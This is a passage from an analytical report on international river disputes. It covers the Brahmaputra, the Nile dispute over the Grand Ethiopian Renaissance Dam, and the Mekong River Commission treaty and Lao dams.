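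Legally, China's obligations to India do not depend on how India treats Pakistan. The customary rules apply to each pair of states separately, so an Indian breach on the Indus would not excuse Chinese harm on the Brahmaputra. But China voted against the 1997 convention and has not accepted the jurisdiction of any court that could hear India's complaint. India therefore has to rely on persuasion, and its treatment of Pakistan matters more there than it would in court.

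Indian officials would also distinguish the cases by pointing to terrorism. This may persuade governments that accept India's account of the Pahalgam attack, but it gives India little protection against China, which could decide for itself, as India did, which grievances were serious enough.

India has a stronger argument in the timing. Both memoranda had expired and China had stopped sending data well before India suspended the Indus treaty in April 2025, and China had approved Medog in late 2024, so the suspension cannot have caused any of this. Nor did it stop China from agreeing in August 2026 to discuss the data again, as relations between the two countries improved. China's cooperation seems to depend more on its relations with India than on whether India is consistent about rivers, and China has been similarly selective with its neighbours on the Mekong.

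Geography helps India too. When Pakistani commentators suggested in 2025 that China might cut off the Brahmaputra in retaliation, Himanta Biswa Sarma, the chief minister of Assam, answered that the river gains most of its water inside India and that a smaller flow might even reduce Assam's floods. His answer is reasonable for annual volume, but it does not address sudden releases or dry-season flow near the border.

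India has therefore probably lost little water because of the suspension so far. It is more likely to lose allies. Bangladesh lies below both India and China on the Brahmaputra and has as much reason as India to want data from Medog and a say in how China runs it. China would find it harder to treat a joint request from the two downstream states as part of its quarrel with India. But Bangladesh is waiting for India to open talks on the Ganges, and it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with China.

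## The Nile: a strong downstream state and the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

Egypt is the last country on the Nile and adds almost nothing to its flow. About 85 per cent of the water that reaches it comes from the Ethiopian highlands, mostly down the Blue Nile, which meets the White Nile at Khartoum in Sudan. Egypt still strongly influenced what its upstream neighbours could build for most of the twentieth century, which is why Zeitoun and Warner treated it as a downstream hydro-hegemon. Ethiopia overcame that influence by building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile. It started construction in 2011 and inaugurated the dam in September 2025, without an agreement with Egypt or Sudan on how to operate it.

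### The agreements of 1929 and 1959

In the 1920s Britain ruled Sudan and the countries around Lake Victoria, and it wanted Egypt and Sudan to grow cotton. In 1929 it promised Egypt a veto over any irrigation or power works on the Nile in the territories it ruled that would harm Egypt by reducing the amount of water, changing when it arrived or lowering its level.

According to Brookings, an American research institute, the 1929 agreement allotted 48 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year to Egypt and 4 bcm to Sudan, out of an average flow of about 84 bcm. The 1959 agreement that replaced it describes these amounts as what the two countries were already using.

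By then Egypt wanted to build the High Dam at Aswan, whose reservoir would flood the Sudanese town of Wadi Halfa, and newly independent Sudan wanted more water. Of the 84 bcm, the two countries kept the 52 they already used. That left 32 bcm, most of which had been flowing into the sea during the flood season. They set aside 10 for evaporation and seepage from the new reservoir and split the other 22, 14.5 to Sudan and 7.5 to Egypt. This brought Egypt's total to 55.5 bcm and Sudan's to 18.5. Egypt also paid Sudan 15 million Egyptian pounds for the flooded land, a side payment from the downstream state to the upstream one.

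These figures account for the whole river. Deribe, in *The 1959 Agreement "For the Full Utilization of the Nile Waters"*, notes that Ethiopia and the other upstream countries had no part in the agreement. If one of them later claimed a share, Egypt and Sudan, the two states with the most to lose, would decide together how much to grant, and each would give up half of that amount.

Ethiopia was independent in 1929, so Britain's promise did not cover it. In a 1902 treaty with Britain, Ethiopia had agreed not to build anything across the Blue Nile that would "arrest" the flow without British and Sudanese consent. Ethiopia does not accept that this treaty restricts it today. In any case, a hydropower dam passes its water downstream except while the reservoir is filling.

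### How Egypt kept its neighbours from building

Until the 1960s, it was mainly British rule that protected Egypt's position on the Nile. The newly independent upstream states then rejected the colonial agreements (Dinar 2012, *The Geographical Dimensions of Hydro-politics*), and Egypt had to rely on its own strength. President Anwar Sadat said in 1978 that Egypt would never hesitate to go to war if anyone tried to deprive it of the Nile. From the 1950s to the mid-1990s, Egypt also supported Eritrean rebels against the Ethiopian government and sided with Somalia in its clashes with Ethiopia, which kept Ethiopia occupied elsewhere. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both sought Egypt's support, so neither had much reason to help a country that challenged Egypt.

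Lack of money was probably the stronger restraint. Ethiopia could not afford a large dam, and development banks avoid lending for one that a downstream country opposes. The World Bank normally requires that the other riparian states be notified of a project, and an objection can delay the loan. Ethiopia's government told the UN Security Council that Egypt had persistently blocked international lenders from supporting the Ethiopian dam (Amde, 2020, *Letter dated 14 May 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Ethiopia*).

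Ethiopia had a poor outside option, like any upstream state without canals or reservoirs. It had no means of using the water, so it let nearly all of it flow downstream, and Egypt paid nothing. Ethiopia protested against Egyptian water projects in 1956, 1957, 1980 and 1997. The protests had no effect at the time, but they allowed Ethiopia to argue later that it had never accepted Egypt's use of the river as a right.

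### The upstream states make their own agreement

Egypt and Ethiopia agreed in 1993 not to harm each other's interests appreciably through their use of the Nile, but left the details for later. In 1999 the basin's governments set up the Nile Basin Initiative, with the World Bank as its main backer. According to Dinar, Egypt wanted to start with shared data and regional cooperation, while Ethiopia wanted to settle the division of the water before cooperating on anything else. Each country's preferred order suited its interests, because Egypt kept its share until a new division was agreed.

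The countries spent thirteen years drafting the Cooperative Framework Agreement but could not agree on one clause, which would have required each state not to "significantly affect the water security" of any other. Egypt and Sudan wanted a promise not to adversely affect the others' water security "and current uses and rights". That wording would have required upstream states to respect the 1959 allocations of 55.5 and 18.5 bcm. The upstream states refused, and five of them signed the agreement without Egypt and Sudan in 2010. Burundi followed in 2011.

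The agreement entered into force on 13 October 2024, after South Sudan added the sixth and final ratification needed to those of Ethiopia, Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda and Burundi. It provides for a permanent commission and adopts equitable utilisation, but does not allocate volumes of water. It does not bind Egypt or Sudan, which have not joined. Its effect so far is mainly political, because Egypt must now either join an institution that other states designed or stay outside it. In October 2026 Egypt's water minister, Hani Sewilam, said that all the basin countries except one, which he did not name, had agreed to reopen the agreement (Egypt Independent, *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations*, 2026).

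### A dam without foreign lenders

Ethiopia launched the dam on 2 April 2011, less than two months after protests forced Hosni Mubarak from the Egyptian presidency. The upheaval weakened Egypt's response but does not explain Ethiopia's decision to build. Amde dates the start of construction to December 2010, before the protests began, and Ethiopia had studied dams on the Blue Nile since the 1950s.

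The government paid for the dam with loans from the state-owned Commercial Bank of Ethiopia, bonds and citizens' donations. The dam cost around $5 billion, a large sum for a poor country, but funding it this way removed Egypt's most effective means of stopping the project. It also made the dam a national cause, so an Ethiopian prime minister who accepted foreign limits on it would be giving away something voters had paid for.

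Dinar argues from this and other cases that students of river politics have paid too much attention to military and economic power and too little to geography, and that Egypt's hold on the Nile was always vulnerable because the country lies downstream. This is a useful corrective to Zeitoun and Warner, but Ethiopia had always been upstream. Between the 1990s and 2011 it gained a bigger economy and a government that could raise the money for the dam. Dinar accepts that geography influences a country's policy but does not determine it.

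The dam stands about 20 kilometres from the Sudanese border. Its reservoir can hold 74 billion cubic metres (bcm), while the Blue Nile carries about 49 bcm there in an average year. Egypt says the reservoir is far too large for a hydropower dam. *Letter dated 1 May 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (Edrees, 2020) cites a 2007 study that found the best storage for the site to be 14.47 bcm. Ethiopia answers that it chose the size after studying its energy needs, the river's flow and climate change, and that in 2013 a panel with Egyptian members found the size consistent with the inflow.

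A reservoir that holds a year and a half of the river's flow can generate power steadily through dry years and catch floods that used to damage Sudan. It can also hold back far more water than India's existing plants on the Chenab. In its letter, Egypt complains separately that the dam has too many turbines. Extra turbines do not let Ethiopia keep more water, but the criticism is fair on cost, because the 5,150 megawatts installed would run at about 35 per cent of capacity on average at the expected 15,692 gigawatt-hours a year.

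### Filling, droughts and refilling

The speed of filling determines how much water the downstream states lose each year. Ethiopia said it could fill the dam in two years but would take four to seven. Egypt wanted Ethiopia to take six to seven years and release 40 billion cubic metres annually, as The National, an Emirati newspaper, reported in 2020.

At its normal operating level of 625 metres above sea level, the reservoir holds about 49 bcm. The table shows the average effect of filling the reservoir to that level or to the top. The figures exclude evaporation and assume an average flow of 49 bcm every year.

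| Years of filling | Stored a year, to 625 metres (bcm) | Left for downstream (bcm) | Stored a year, to the top (bcm) | Left for downstream (bcm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 37.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 39.2 | 14.8 | 34.2 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 42.0 | 10.6 | 38.4 |

With average rain, filling to the operating level in five years would leave almost exactly the 40 bcm that Egypt wanted, so the two countries were mostly arguing about dry years.

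Suppose the reservoir is at its operating level and the river then brings only 35 bcm a year for five years. If Ethiopia passes on what arrives, Sudan and Egypt get 35 bcm a year. If it must release 40, it takes 5 bcm a year out of storage, or 25 in all, and the reservoir falls to about half its starting volume. The lower level reduces the force of the water on the turbines, so each cubic metre generates less electricity.

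Ethiopia can point out that, in the drought years taken alone, a release of 40 gives Egypt more water than an undammed river would. But the water in Ethiopia's reservoir would have flowed downstream in earlier years, and Egypt could have saved some of it behind its own dam at Aswan, so Egypt can be seen as asking for part of its former reserve back.

The end of a drought causes another problem, because Ethiopia and Egypt then both have reservoirs to refill. If the flow returns to 49 bcm a year and Ethiopia must still release 40, it needs nearly three years to recover the 25 bcm. Without a release rule, Ethiopia could store all 25 in one year and release only 24 downstream while the Aswan reservoir was also low.

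The Aswan High Dam gives Egypt considerable protection against drought. Its reservoir, Lake Nasser, can hold 162 bcm, almost three years of Egypt's allotment, though about a fifth of that lies too low to use. Amde notes that this reserve brought Egypt through the droughts of the 1980s with little damage, while over a million Ethiopians died in the famine. Egypt estimates that losing 1 bcm would destroy the incomes of 290,000 people and take 130,000 hectares out of cultivation. A lasting cut might cause such losses, but one dry year would not while Lake Nasser was reasonably full.

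### When a release rule becomes a water share

Ethiopia insisted that the talks were about operating one dam, not dividing the Nile. Egypt replied that it did not object to Ethiopian electricity and only wanted protection in droughts. But a promise to release a fixed volume of water is very hard to separate from a promise to deliver it forever.

If Ethiopia must release 40 of the Blue Nile's 49 bcm every year, it keeps 9 bcm. Evaporation from the reservoir would take perhaps 2 of those, leaving about 7 for any future irrigation upstream of the dam. A rule that applies only in droughts could also limit irrigation. Suppose the rule takes effect when 37 bcm or less enters the reservoir in a year. If Ethiopian farmers eventually use 12 bcm upstream, inflow in an average year will fall to 37 bcm and count as a drought, and Ethiopia will have to draw down its reservoir to make up for its own irrigation.

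Ethiopia had reason to worry about this. According to Amde, an Egyptian proposal of August 2019 called for the river's natural flow to continue, for guaranteed releases whatever the rainfall, for an Egyptian presence at the dam, and for Lake Nasser to stay at 165 metres. Ethiopia cannot control the lake's level, since Egypt could lower it by using more water, and Ethiopia would then have to release more.

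But Egypt's fear is also well founded. If the rule counts only the water that reaches the dam, Ethiopia can avoid it by diverting water upstream of the dam. The two countries could agree to adjust the drought thresholds as Ethiopia's farms expand, but they would first have to settle how much water Ethiopia may use. That would mean dividing the Nile's water, which Ethiopia wanted to keep out of the talks. In June 2020 Ethiopia promised to follow operating rules once the parties agreed on them, but refused to let any volumes in those rules limit its future use of the river.

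### The 2015 Declaration of Principles

An expert panel with two members from each country and four outsiders reviewed the project from 2011 to 2013. Egypt later quoted the panel's finding that Ethiopia's studies of downstream effects were "very basic", while Ethiopia quoted its finding that the dam's design met international standards. The panel recommended two further studies of the downstream effects, and in 2016 the three governments hired a French firm, BRLi, to do them.

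The studies stalled over the baseline for measuring harm. Egypt wanted the firm to measure changes from Egypt's current water use. Ethiopia refused, because any Ethiopian use would then count as a loss to Egypt, and the 1959 shares would become the standard without anyone having agreed to that. Each government also blames the other for blocking messages to the consultants.

Meanwhile, the leaders of Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan had signed the *Agreement on Declaration of Principles* (2015) in Khartoum. It repeats the rules of equitable utilisation and no significant harm, and gives the downstream countries priority in buying the dam's electricity. The three countries would use the studies to agree on rules for filling the reservoir "in parallel with the construction", and they allowed fifteen months for this.

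Egypt argues that Ethiopia therefore could not start filling without an agreement. Ethiopia argues that filling is part of construction, so it could go ahead while the talks continued. Egypt's reading fits the purpose better, since there would be little point in agreeing on rules for a reservoir that was already full. But the declaration does not forbid filling without an agreement, and a country that wanted a veto should have insisted on one. Under the declaration, the dam's owner may also adjust the annual operating rules "from time to time".

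The declaration gave Ethiopia the downstream states' written acceptance of the dam's existence and gave Egypt a commitment to negotiate. Tawfik (2015), in *The Declaration of Principles on Ethiopia’s Renaissance Dam*, reported Egyptian complaints that the text did not mention Egypt's historical rights. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, observed that the three governments had put off the rules for filling and operation. A later brief from IDE-JETRO, a Japanese institute, concluded that Egypt's signature and its allies' neutrality had left Ethiopia free to keep filling the reservoir.

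### The Washington talks

Egypt asked the United States and the World Bank to join the talks in 2019. Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan then met twelve times between November 2019 and February 2020, and Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury Secretary, chaired the joint sessions of foreign and water ministers. The countries agreed on many terms. Ethiopia would normally fill the reservoir in July and August, when the river is high, and continue into September in wet years. It would store 4.9 billion cubic metres in the first year and 13.5 billion in the second, about 10 and 28 per cent of the average annual flow, which would raise the water to 595 metres. With average or better rain, filling would finish in five years. In normal years after that, Ethiopia would hold the reservoir at 625 metres and release as much water each year as flowed in.

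Under the American draft, Ethiopia would also have to release additional water from storage in three kinds of dry spell: when the year's inflow fell to 37 bcm, when releases averaged less than 39 bcm over four years, or when they averaged less than 40 bcm over five. According to Egypt, the dam could still generate at least 80 per cent of its power in the worst drought. Later disputes that political talks failed to settle would go to binding arbitration.

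Egypt says all three delegations accepted the drought rules on 30 January 2020, but Ethiopia changed its mind that evening and the next morning. Ethiopia also rejected the arbitration clause and a sentence requiring future upstream projects to follow international law. It missed the last meeting, on 27 and 28 February. Egypt initialled the text anyway, but Sudan did not.

According to Ethiopia, there was no agreement for it to reject. It said it had accepted the United States and the World Bank only as observers and had declined their mid-February offer to write the legal text. It asked to postpone the final meeting, but the others met without it. It objected that the text would severely limit the dam's output, impose impractical rules, restrict upstream development, override Ethiopia's right to run its own dam, and amount to a water-sharing treaty that ignored the other Nile countries.

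Outsiders cannot check what happened on the evening of 30 January. Sewilam went further in October 2026, saying that all three countries had approved the whole draft, but Egypt's 2020 letter contradicts this by listing several provisions that Ethiopia rejected. The text of the declaration favours Ethiopia on the mediators' status because its article on mediation requires the three countries to make a joint request. However, Ethiopia had agreed in November 2019 that they would turn to that article if they had not settled by 15 January.

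Accepting the sentence about international law would probably have been Ethiopia's largest concession in the text. Egypt and Ethiopia disagree about what international law requires, and arbitrators could have decided whether Ethiopia's next dam was lawful. Edrees calls Ethiopia's refusal of the sentence unreasonable, and the wording looks harmless, but this risk gave Ethiopia a reason to refuse it.

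The United States became harder to regard as neutral afterwards. It declared that Ethiopia should not fill the dam without an agreement, which was Egypt's position, and later that year suspended some of its aid to Ethiopia. In October 2020 President Donald Trump said publicly that Egypt might blow up the dam. Such pressure can bring a party to a deal if it needs what the broker can withhold, but Ethiopia had already paid for most of the dam, and giving in to a foreign threat would have been very unpopular at home.

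The Washington brokers also offered no money, whereas on the Indus the World Bank had found donors to pay for Pakistan's replacement works. As both governments describe it, the Washington text limited what Ethiopia could do with its dam and gave it nothing new except Egypt's consent.

### The African Union and the Security Council

In April 2020 Ethiopia proposed an agreement covering only the first two years of filling. Egypt refused because the agreement would leave it with no rules for later droughts, and Sudan's prime minister also thought a partial agreement might not be tenable. Egypt then took the dispute to the Security Council.

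At a UN Security Council meeting on 29 June 2020, Egypt's foreign minister, Sameh Shoukry, asked for a resolution that would encourage an agreement within two weeks and prevent unilateral steps until then. All fifteen members supported new talks under the African Union but took no immediate action, according to Enterprise's *Egypt pushes for UN Security Council resolution on GERD* (2020). Ethiopia began filling the reservoir that July.

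African Union mediation suited Ethiopia, which hosts the organization's headquarters and had long wanted an African forum. The Union's chairmen, first from South Africa and then from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, convened meetings and looked for compromises without pressing either side. Early in 2021 Sudan proposed that the United Nations, the European Union and the United States join the African Union as mediators, and Egypt backed the idea. Ethiopia refused, which was one reason talks in Kinshasa failed that April. Ethiopia needed an agreement less urgently than Egypt and Sudan because it could keep building the dam during the talks.

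Al-Monitor (2021) reported that Egypt wrote to the Council again that June, before the second filling, and accused Ethiopia of imposing a fait accompli. In September the Council issued a statement encouraging the three countries to resume talks under the African Union and reach a binding agreement within a reasonable time. It added that the statement set no precedent for other rivers. Several Council members have upstream dams and did not want the Council to become a court for water disputes.

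Egypt broke off the talks in December 2023. In September 2024, it protested to the Council about the fifth filling and wrote that thirteen years of negotiations had ended, the energy newsletter MEES reported.

None of these brokers could have easily compelled Ethiopia, but the choice among them still mattered because each side wanted the forum that favoured it. Egypt wanted powerful outsiders and a deadline, while Ethiopia wanted consensus and time. By insisting on a complete agreement, Egypt also went without the agreed limits and shared data that a deal on the first two years would have given it at the start of filling, although such a deal would not have protected it in later droughts.

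### What filling did downstream

In July 2020, before Ethiopia announced that it was storing water, Sudanese officials noticed a sharp fall in the Blue Nile at the border. Some of Khartoum's waterworks stopped for a time because the river dropped below their intakes. In 2021 Ethiopia stored much less than the 13.5 bcm it had planned, because the middle of the dam was not yet high enough. It stored larger amounts in the next three rainy seasons.

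Egypt did not suffer the shortage it had feared, because rain was plentiful on the highlands for most of these years and Lake Nasser made up the shortfall in the river's flow. In June 2026 Sewilam called the lake's reserves "very reassuring" (Egypt Independent, *Egypt reaffirms position on returning to GERD negotiations*, 2026). Those reserves would still have been larger if Ethiopia had not held water back. Because most years were wet, nobody has seen how Ethiopia would operate the dam in a long drought.

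Sudan is more exposed to sudden changes in flow because its Roseires dam lies a short way downstream and is far smaller. It also has more to gain from steady flows, which would reduce floods and let farmers irrigate in the dry season. More irrigation in Sudan may be a problem for Egypt, since Sudan has usually taken less than its 18.5 bcm share and the remainder has flowed on to Aswan.

Ethiopia inaugurated the dam on 9 September 2025. Weeks later, floods hit Sudan and low-lying parts of the Nile Delta, and Egypt accused Ethiopia of recklessly releasing water from a reservoir it had filled too high. Ethiopia denied this and said the dam had reduced the flood. A shared release schedule would have let Sudan make room in its own reservoirs without requiring Egypt or Ethiopia to give up any water.

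### Bargaining over a finished dam

The completed dam has weakened most of Egypt's old means of influence. Egypt can no longer block financing, because Ethiopia has already paid for the dam. An attack before the reservoir filled would have harmed mainly Ethiopia, but breaching the full dam could send much of its water through Sudan, Egypt's closest partner in the dispute. Before 2020, Egypt's consent might have brought Ethiopia foreign loans and some safety from attack. Ethiopia's outside option has since improved because it can generate and sell electricity without that consent.

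Now that the filling is over, Egypt has less to fear in normal years, because a hydropower dam must release water to earn money. The two countries still have reason to make a deal about long droughts, and rough figures suggest that both could gain. If a drought rule reduced the dam's expected output by a fifth, Ethiopia would lose about 3,100 gigawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $160 million at an assumed 5 US cents a kilowatt-hour. Egypt estimates that losing 1 bcm costs it $430 million in farm production, so an extra release of 5 bcm would be worth over $2 billion. Even if that estimate is five times too high, Egypt could compensate Ethiopia for the lost electricity and still gain.

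Neither government proposed such a payment in its 2020 letter. Egypt thinks the water is already its own, and paying for it would suggest otherwise. Ethiopia would worry that accepting money for 5 bcm committed it to releasing that volume. A payment for each drought release, with a clause saying that the payment did not affect either country's rights, might meet both objections. The United States similarly denied any legal claim when it promised water to Mexico in 1906.

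In January 2026 Trump wrote to Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, offering to resume American mediation. He described the subject as the sharing of the Nile's water, a description Ethiopia does not want to use. He repeated his interest when he met Sisi in June. Sewilam welcomed the Americans' good faith but said that there were no negotiations and that Egypt would enter new ones only if they guaranteed its water rights. In August Massad Boulos, Trump's adviser on Africa, offered to bring the three countries together and provide technical support, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Signals Readiness to Resume GERD Mediation As Nile Dispute Persists* (2026). Technical support would help with drought modelling, but Ethiopia has heard Trump take Egypt's side and would probably want something more tangible.

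By then Egypt was also worried about other dams. *Ethiopia's New Blue Nile Dams Rattle Egypt* (Ncube, 2026) reported that Ethiopia planned three more on the Blue Nile above the existing one. Ethiopia's water minister reaffirmed the plans in August, according to Al-Monitor's *How Ethiopia’s new dams test Egypt’s ability to defend its Nile red lines* (2026). An unnamed Egyptian source said that Egypt had wide-ranging tools to defend its interests but did not say what they were.

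In the autumn, Egypt's prime minister, Mostafa Madbouly, committed the government to a diplomatic solution, according to The National's *Egypt committed to diplomatic solution on Nile dam dispute with Ethiopia* (2026). On 25 October Sisi warned that anyone betting on Egypt to accept a fait accompli would lose. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's water ministry called the next day for data sharing and "hydro-diplomacy". The ministry did not offer a binding agreement.

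On 2 November Egypt and Sudan jointly reaffirmed their rights under the 1959 agreement and called on Ethiopia to return to negotiations. Egypt Independent's *Egypt-Sudan sign agreement to defend water security* (2026) reports that they want only the three countries to take part. Ethiopia would rather involve the rest of the basin, where most governments share its view of the old treaties. allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026) reports that the same statement reserved governance of the Red Sea for its coastal countries. Ethiopia is landlocked and wants access to that sea, so Egypt can obstruct that effort, or could offer help in exchange for rules on the Nile's water.

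Egypt has treated other upstream states more gently. In September 2026 it accepted South Sudan's planned Grand Fula Dam after reviewing the technical studies, and it is paying for water projects elsewhere in the basin. This lends some support to its claim that it objects to building without consultation rather than to dams as such. Egypt's approach also gives South Sudan, whose ratification brought the Cooperative Framework Agreement into force, a reason to stay on good terms with Cairo. But most of Egypt's water comes from Ethiopia. Ethiopia would have to fill each new Blue Nile reservoir, and the two countries have no agreed rule for doing so.

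## The Mekong: an upstream power outside the treaty

The Mekong runs through China for almost half its length, then along or through Myanmar, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. The last four have worked together on the river since 1957 and signed a treaty in 1995. China lies upstream of them all and has built the river's largest dams, but it has never joined the treaty. The downstream countries have learned about those dams from whatever data China chose to send and, more recently, from satellites.

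China supplies a larger share of the Mekong's water in the dry months than over the whole year. In *Water diplomacy and conflict management in the Mekong*, Kittikhoun and Staubli (2018) put the average flow at about 475 cubic kilometres a year. Laos contributes 41 per cent, Cambodia 19, China 17, Thailand 15, Vietnam 8 and Myanmar less than 1. In the dry season, from December to May, the upper basin's share can reach 40 per cent.

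Cambodia and Vietnam depend on the Mekong's annual flood as well as its dry-season flow. The flood reverses the Tonle Sap river at Phnom Penh and fills a lake that grows to about five times its dry-season area. The lake supports one of the world's most productive freshwater fisheries. Over the dry months, it drains back into the Mekong and helps keep seawater out of Vietnam's delta, where the country grows much of its rice.

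### The Mekong Committee and its veto

The United Nations and the United States both studied the lower Mekong in the 1950s and urged the countries there to develop it together. In September 1957 Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and South Vietnam set up the Mekong Committee, with a charter that UN lawyers had drafted. Western governments hoped shared dams and irrigation would help keep communism out of the region, according to the *In-Depth Case Study for the Mekong River Basin* by the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a programme that would "dwarf" the Tennessee Valley Authority.

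The committee began with measurements. A UN mission led by an American general, Raymond Wheeler, recommended five years of surveys, at a cost of about $9 million, before anyone built anything. Wolf and Newton report in *Case Study Transboundary Dispute Resolution* that by the end of 1965 twenty countries, eleven international agencies and several private organisations had pledged more than $100 million. The river gauges kept working through the wars that followed. In a 1965 deal over the Nam Ngum, a tributary in Laos, donors financed a dam through the committee because Laos could not afford one, and Thailand, which wanted electricity, bought the power. The payments and the electricity continued even when the two countries were fighting.

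The large dams on the main river never reached that stage. A 1970 plan listed about 180 projects, but the countries completed only 16.

In January 1975 the four governments declared that none of them could make major use of the main river's water without the others' prior approval, which gave each country a veto. Within months communist forces had won in Cambodia and South Vietnam, the United States had cut off its funding, and Cambodia's new rulers, the Khmer Rouge, had left the committee. Kittikhoun and Staubli partly credit the veto with keeping the lower Mekong free of dams for so long. War and lack of money probably mattered more, since they left no government able to build one.

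### From a veto to a duty to consult

Cambodia asked to rejoin the committee in 1991, after its peace agreement. Thailand objected to reviving the old rules when Cambodia returned. The Thai economy had grown quickly, and the government could now pay for its own projects. It wanted to irrigate the dry north-east and to send Mekong water into the Chao Phraya, the river that runs through Bangkok. In 1992 Thailand cancelled a committee meeting at two days' notice and had the UN Development Programme remove the head of the secretariat. The Programme then arranged informal talks in Hong Kong and paid for a legal adviser, and the four countries signed a new treaty on 5 April 1995.

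The *Agreement on the Cooperation for the Sustainable Development of the Mekong River* (1995) replaced the general veto with duties that depend on the place, the season and whether the water leaves the basin.

| Proposed use | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Moving water from the main river to another basin | All four must agree | Consultation |
| Using water from the main river within the basin | Consultation | Notification |
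| Any use of a tributary | Notification | Notification |

Notification means telling the other treaty members about a project. Consultation also means giving them data and time, normally six months, to assess it, with the aim of reaching agreement. The treaty defines consultation as "neither a right to veto the use nor unilateral right to use water" without regard for the other members. A hydropower dam on the main river uses water all year, so it requires consultation.

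The three other countries had wanted to keep the veto, but Thailand could have left the committee and built with its own money, and the committee could not have stopped it. They kept a veto only over dry-season diversions to other basins. In return, Thailand accepted minimum flows in the dry season and enough water in the wet season to fill the Tonle Sap lake, although the countries put off setting the figures. The GEF study adds that this was easier for Thailand because it expected China's new dams to release more water in the dry season. China had not promised the four countries any such releases.

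Laos wanted disputes to go to the International Court of Justice or binding arbitration, but Thailand refused. Disputes instead go first to the new Mekong River Commission and then to the governments, which can bring in a mediator only if they all agree. Pakistan could not have obtained its rulings against India under rules like these. Any member can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

### Xayaburi

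Laos proposed the first dam on the lower river, the 1,285-megawatt Xayaburi project, in September 2010. The commission's secretariat and outside experts reviewed the design and found gaps, mainly in its plans for getting migrating fish past the dam and for handling the sediment behind it. Consultants working for the commission recommended delaying all dams on the main river for ten years. As the six-month consultation ended in April 2011, Cambodia and Vietnam in particular asked for more time. Laos replied that it had done what the treaty required.

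Under the 1995 rules the commission decides unanimously, so Laos, which was building the dam, could block an extension that would delay it. Under the 1975 rules, any single member could have stopped the dam.

In November 2011 the four prime ministers agreed to commission a study of development on the main river. Their ministers met the next month and still could not agree on Xayaburi. Laos started building the dam in 2012. The study was not finished until 2017, and the plant has run since 2019.

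The consultation led Laos to spend hundreds of millions of dollars redesigning the dam to let more fish and sediment through. Kittikhoun and Staubli, who both worked at the commission's secretariat, regard this as a success that critics overlook. They are partly right, since the review publicly identified the dam's faults and gave donors and campaigners specific changes to demand. But the commission had no formal process for checking the changes, and Laos sent it only some of the information.

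In 2013 Laos tried to avoid consultation on its next dam, Don Sahong, two kilometres upstream of Cambodia, by only notifying the other members. It agreed to consult after they objected, but that consultation also ended without agreement. The members issued their first joint statement in 2017, on the Pak Beng dam. In it they called on Laos to make every effort to limit the harm, and the statement led to a plan for exchanging information during design, construction and operation. By then the members were negotiating how Laos would build its dams and had stopped seriously contesting whether it would.

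### Laos and its customers

Laos uses little of the electricity it could generate, so its dams depend on foreign buyers. A Thai company developed Xayaburi, Thai banks lent the money, and in October 2011, while the four governments were still arguing about the dam, Thailand's state electricity company signed a contract to buy about 95 per cent of the power. Thailand had a better chance of stopping Xayaburi by refusing to buy its power than by anything it said in the consultation. Thai officials seem to have understood this by 2021, when they suggested that Thailand might not buy power from Sanakham, a dam Laos planned just above a stretch of the river that the two countries share.

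Thailand has nevertheless signed contracts to buy power from three more Lao dams on the main river, at Luang Prabang, Pak Lay and Pak Beng. Cambodia asked for a delay to the Don Sahong dam and now buys electricity from it. A Vietnamese state company was an early partner in the Luang Prabang dam, though Vietnam has the most to lose from dams that trap sediment bound for the delta. These arrangements work as side payments, but the money and electricity go to governments and power companies, while the losses fall mostly on people who fish and farm along the river.

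Laos is also downstream of China. Its Xayaburi dam stores little water, so extra dry-season flow from China's reservoirs lets it generate more power, at no charge to Laos. A sudden cut in China's releases reduces the dam's output. Laos also relies on Chinese companies and lenders to build dams, including Pak Beng. It therefore has less reason than Vietnam or Cambodia to press China for limits on storage, and such limits could also be applied to its own dams.

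Many of those dams are on tributaries, where the treaty requires only notification. The East-West Center, an American research institute, points out that they also trap sediment and change the flow but escape the closer scrutiny of consultation. Vietnam has also dammed a tributary. In February 2000 it tested a turbine at its Yali Falls dam, about 70 kilometres upstream of Cambodia, and the surge of water killed people and livestock. Vietnam then agreed to release water gradually and normally to give 15 days' notice, but critics found that the warnings did not reach villages without telephones or radios.

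Cambodia, upstream of Vietnam, has also used the rule on tributaries. In August 2023 it notified the commission of the Funan Techo canal, which is to run about 180 kilometres from the river near Phnom Penh to the Gulf of Thailand, so that Cambodian cargo can avoid Vietnamese ports. Cambodia called it a tributary project and expected it to take less than 4 cubic metres of water a second. That is a tiny share of the river's flow even in the dry season, but the canal's banks could block floodwater that now spreads across the border into the delta. Vietnam asked for more information. If the canal is judged to take water from the main river and out of the basin, Cambodia would need the other members' agreement to use it in the dry season. Cambodia broke ground on the canal in August 2024, and in April 2025 Cambodian and Chinese companies signed a deal worth about $1.2 billion to build most of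 it.

### Why China stayed out

The four lower countries decided in October 1992 to negotiate without China and Myanmar. Thailand had wanted to include them, and one of its arguments against the veto was that China would never accept one. Vietnam preferred to settle the rules first and present them to China afterwards. The treaty lets any other riparian state join if it accepts the obligations and the members consent. China and Myanmar instead became "dialogue partners" in 1996, which lets them attend meetings without taking on any obligations. They and the commission marked thirty years of this arrangement in September 2026, according to AKP's *MRC, China and Myanmar Mark 30 Years of Dialogue on Mekong Cooperation* (2026).

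China would have given up considerable freedom by joining the treaty. In 1995 it had one dam operating on the main river and planned many more. It would have had to send its neighbours the designs of each new dam and wait while they assessed them. It would also have shared responsibility for maintaining minimum flows. If a member receives valid evidence that its activity is causing substantial damage, it must stop that activity immediately until the countries have determined who is responsible.

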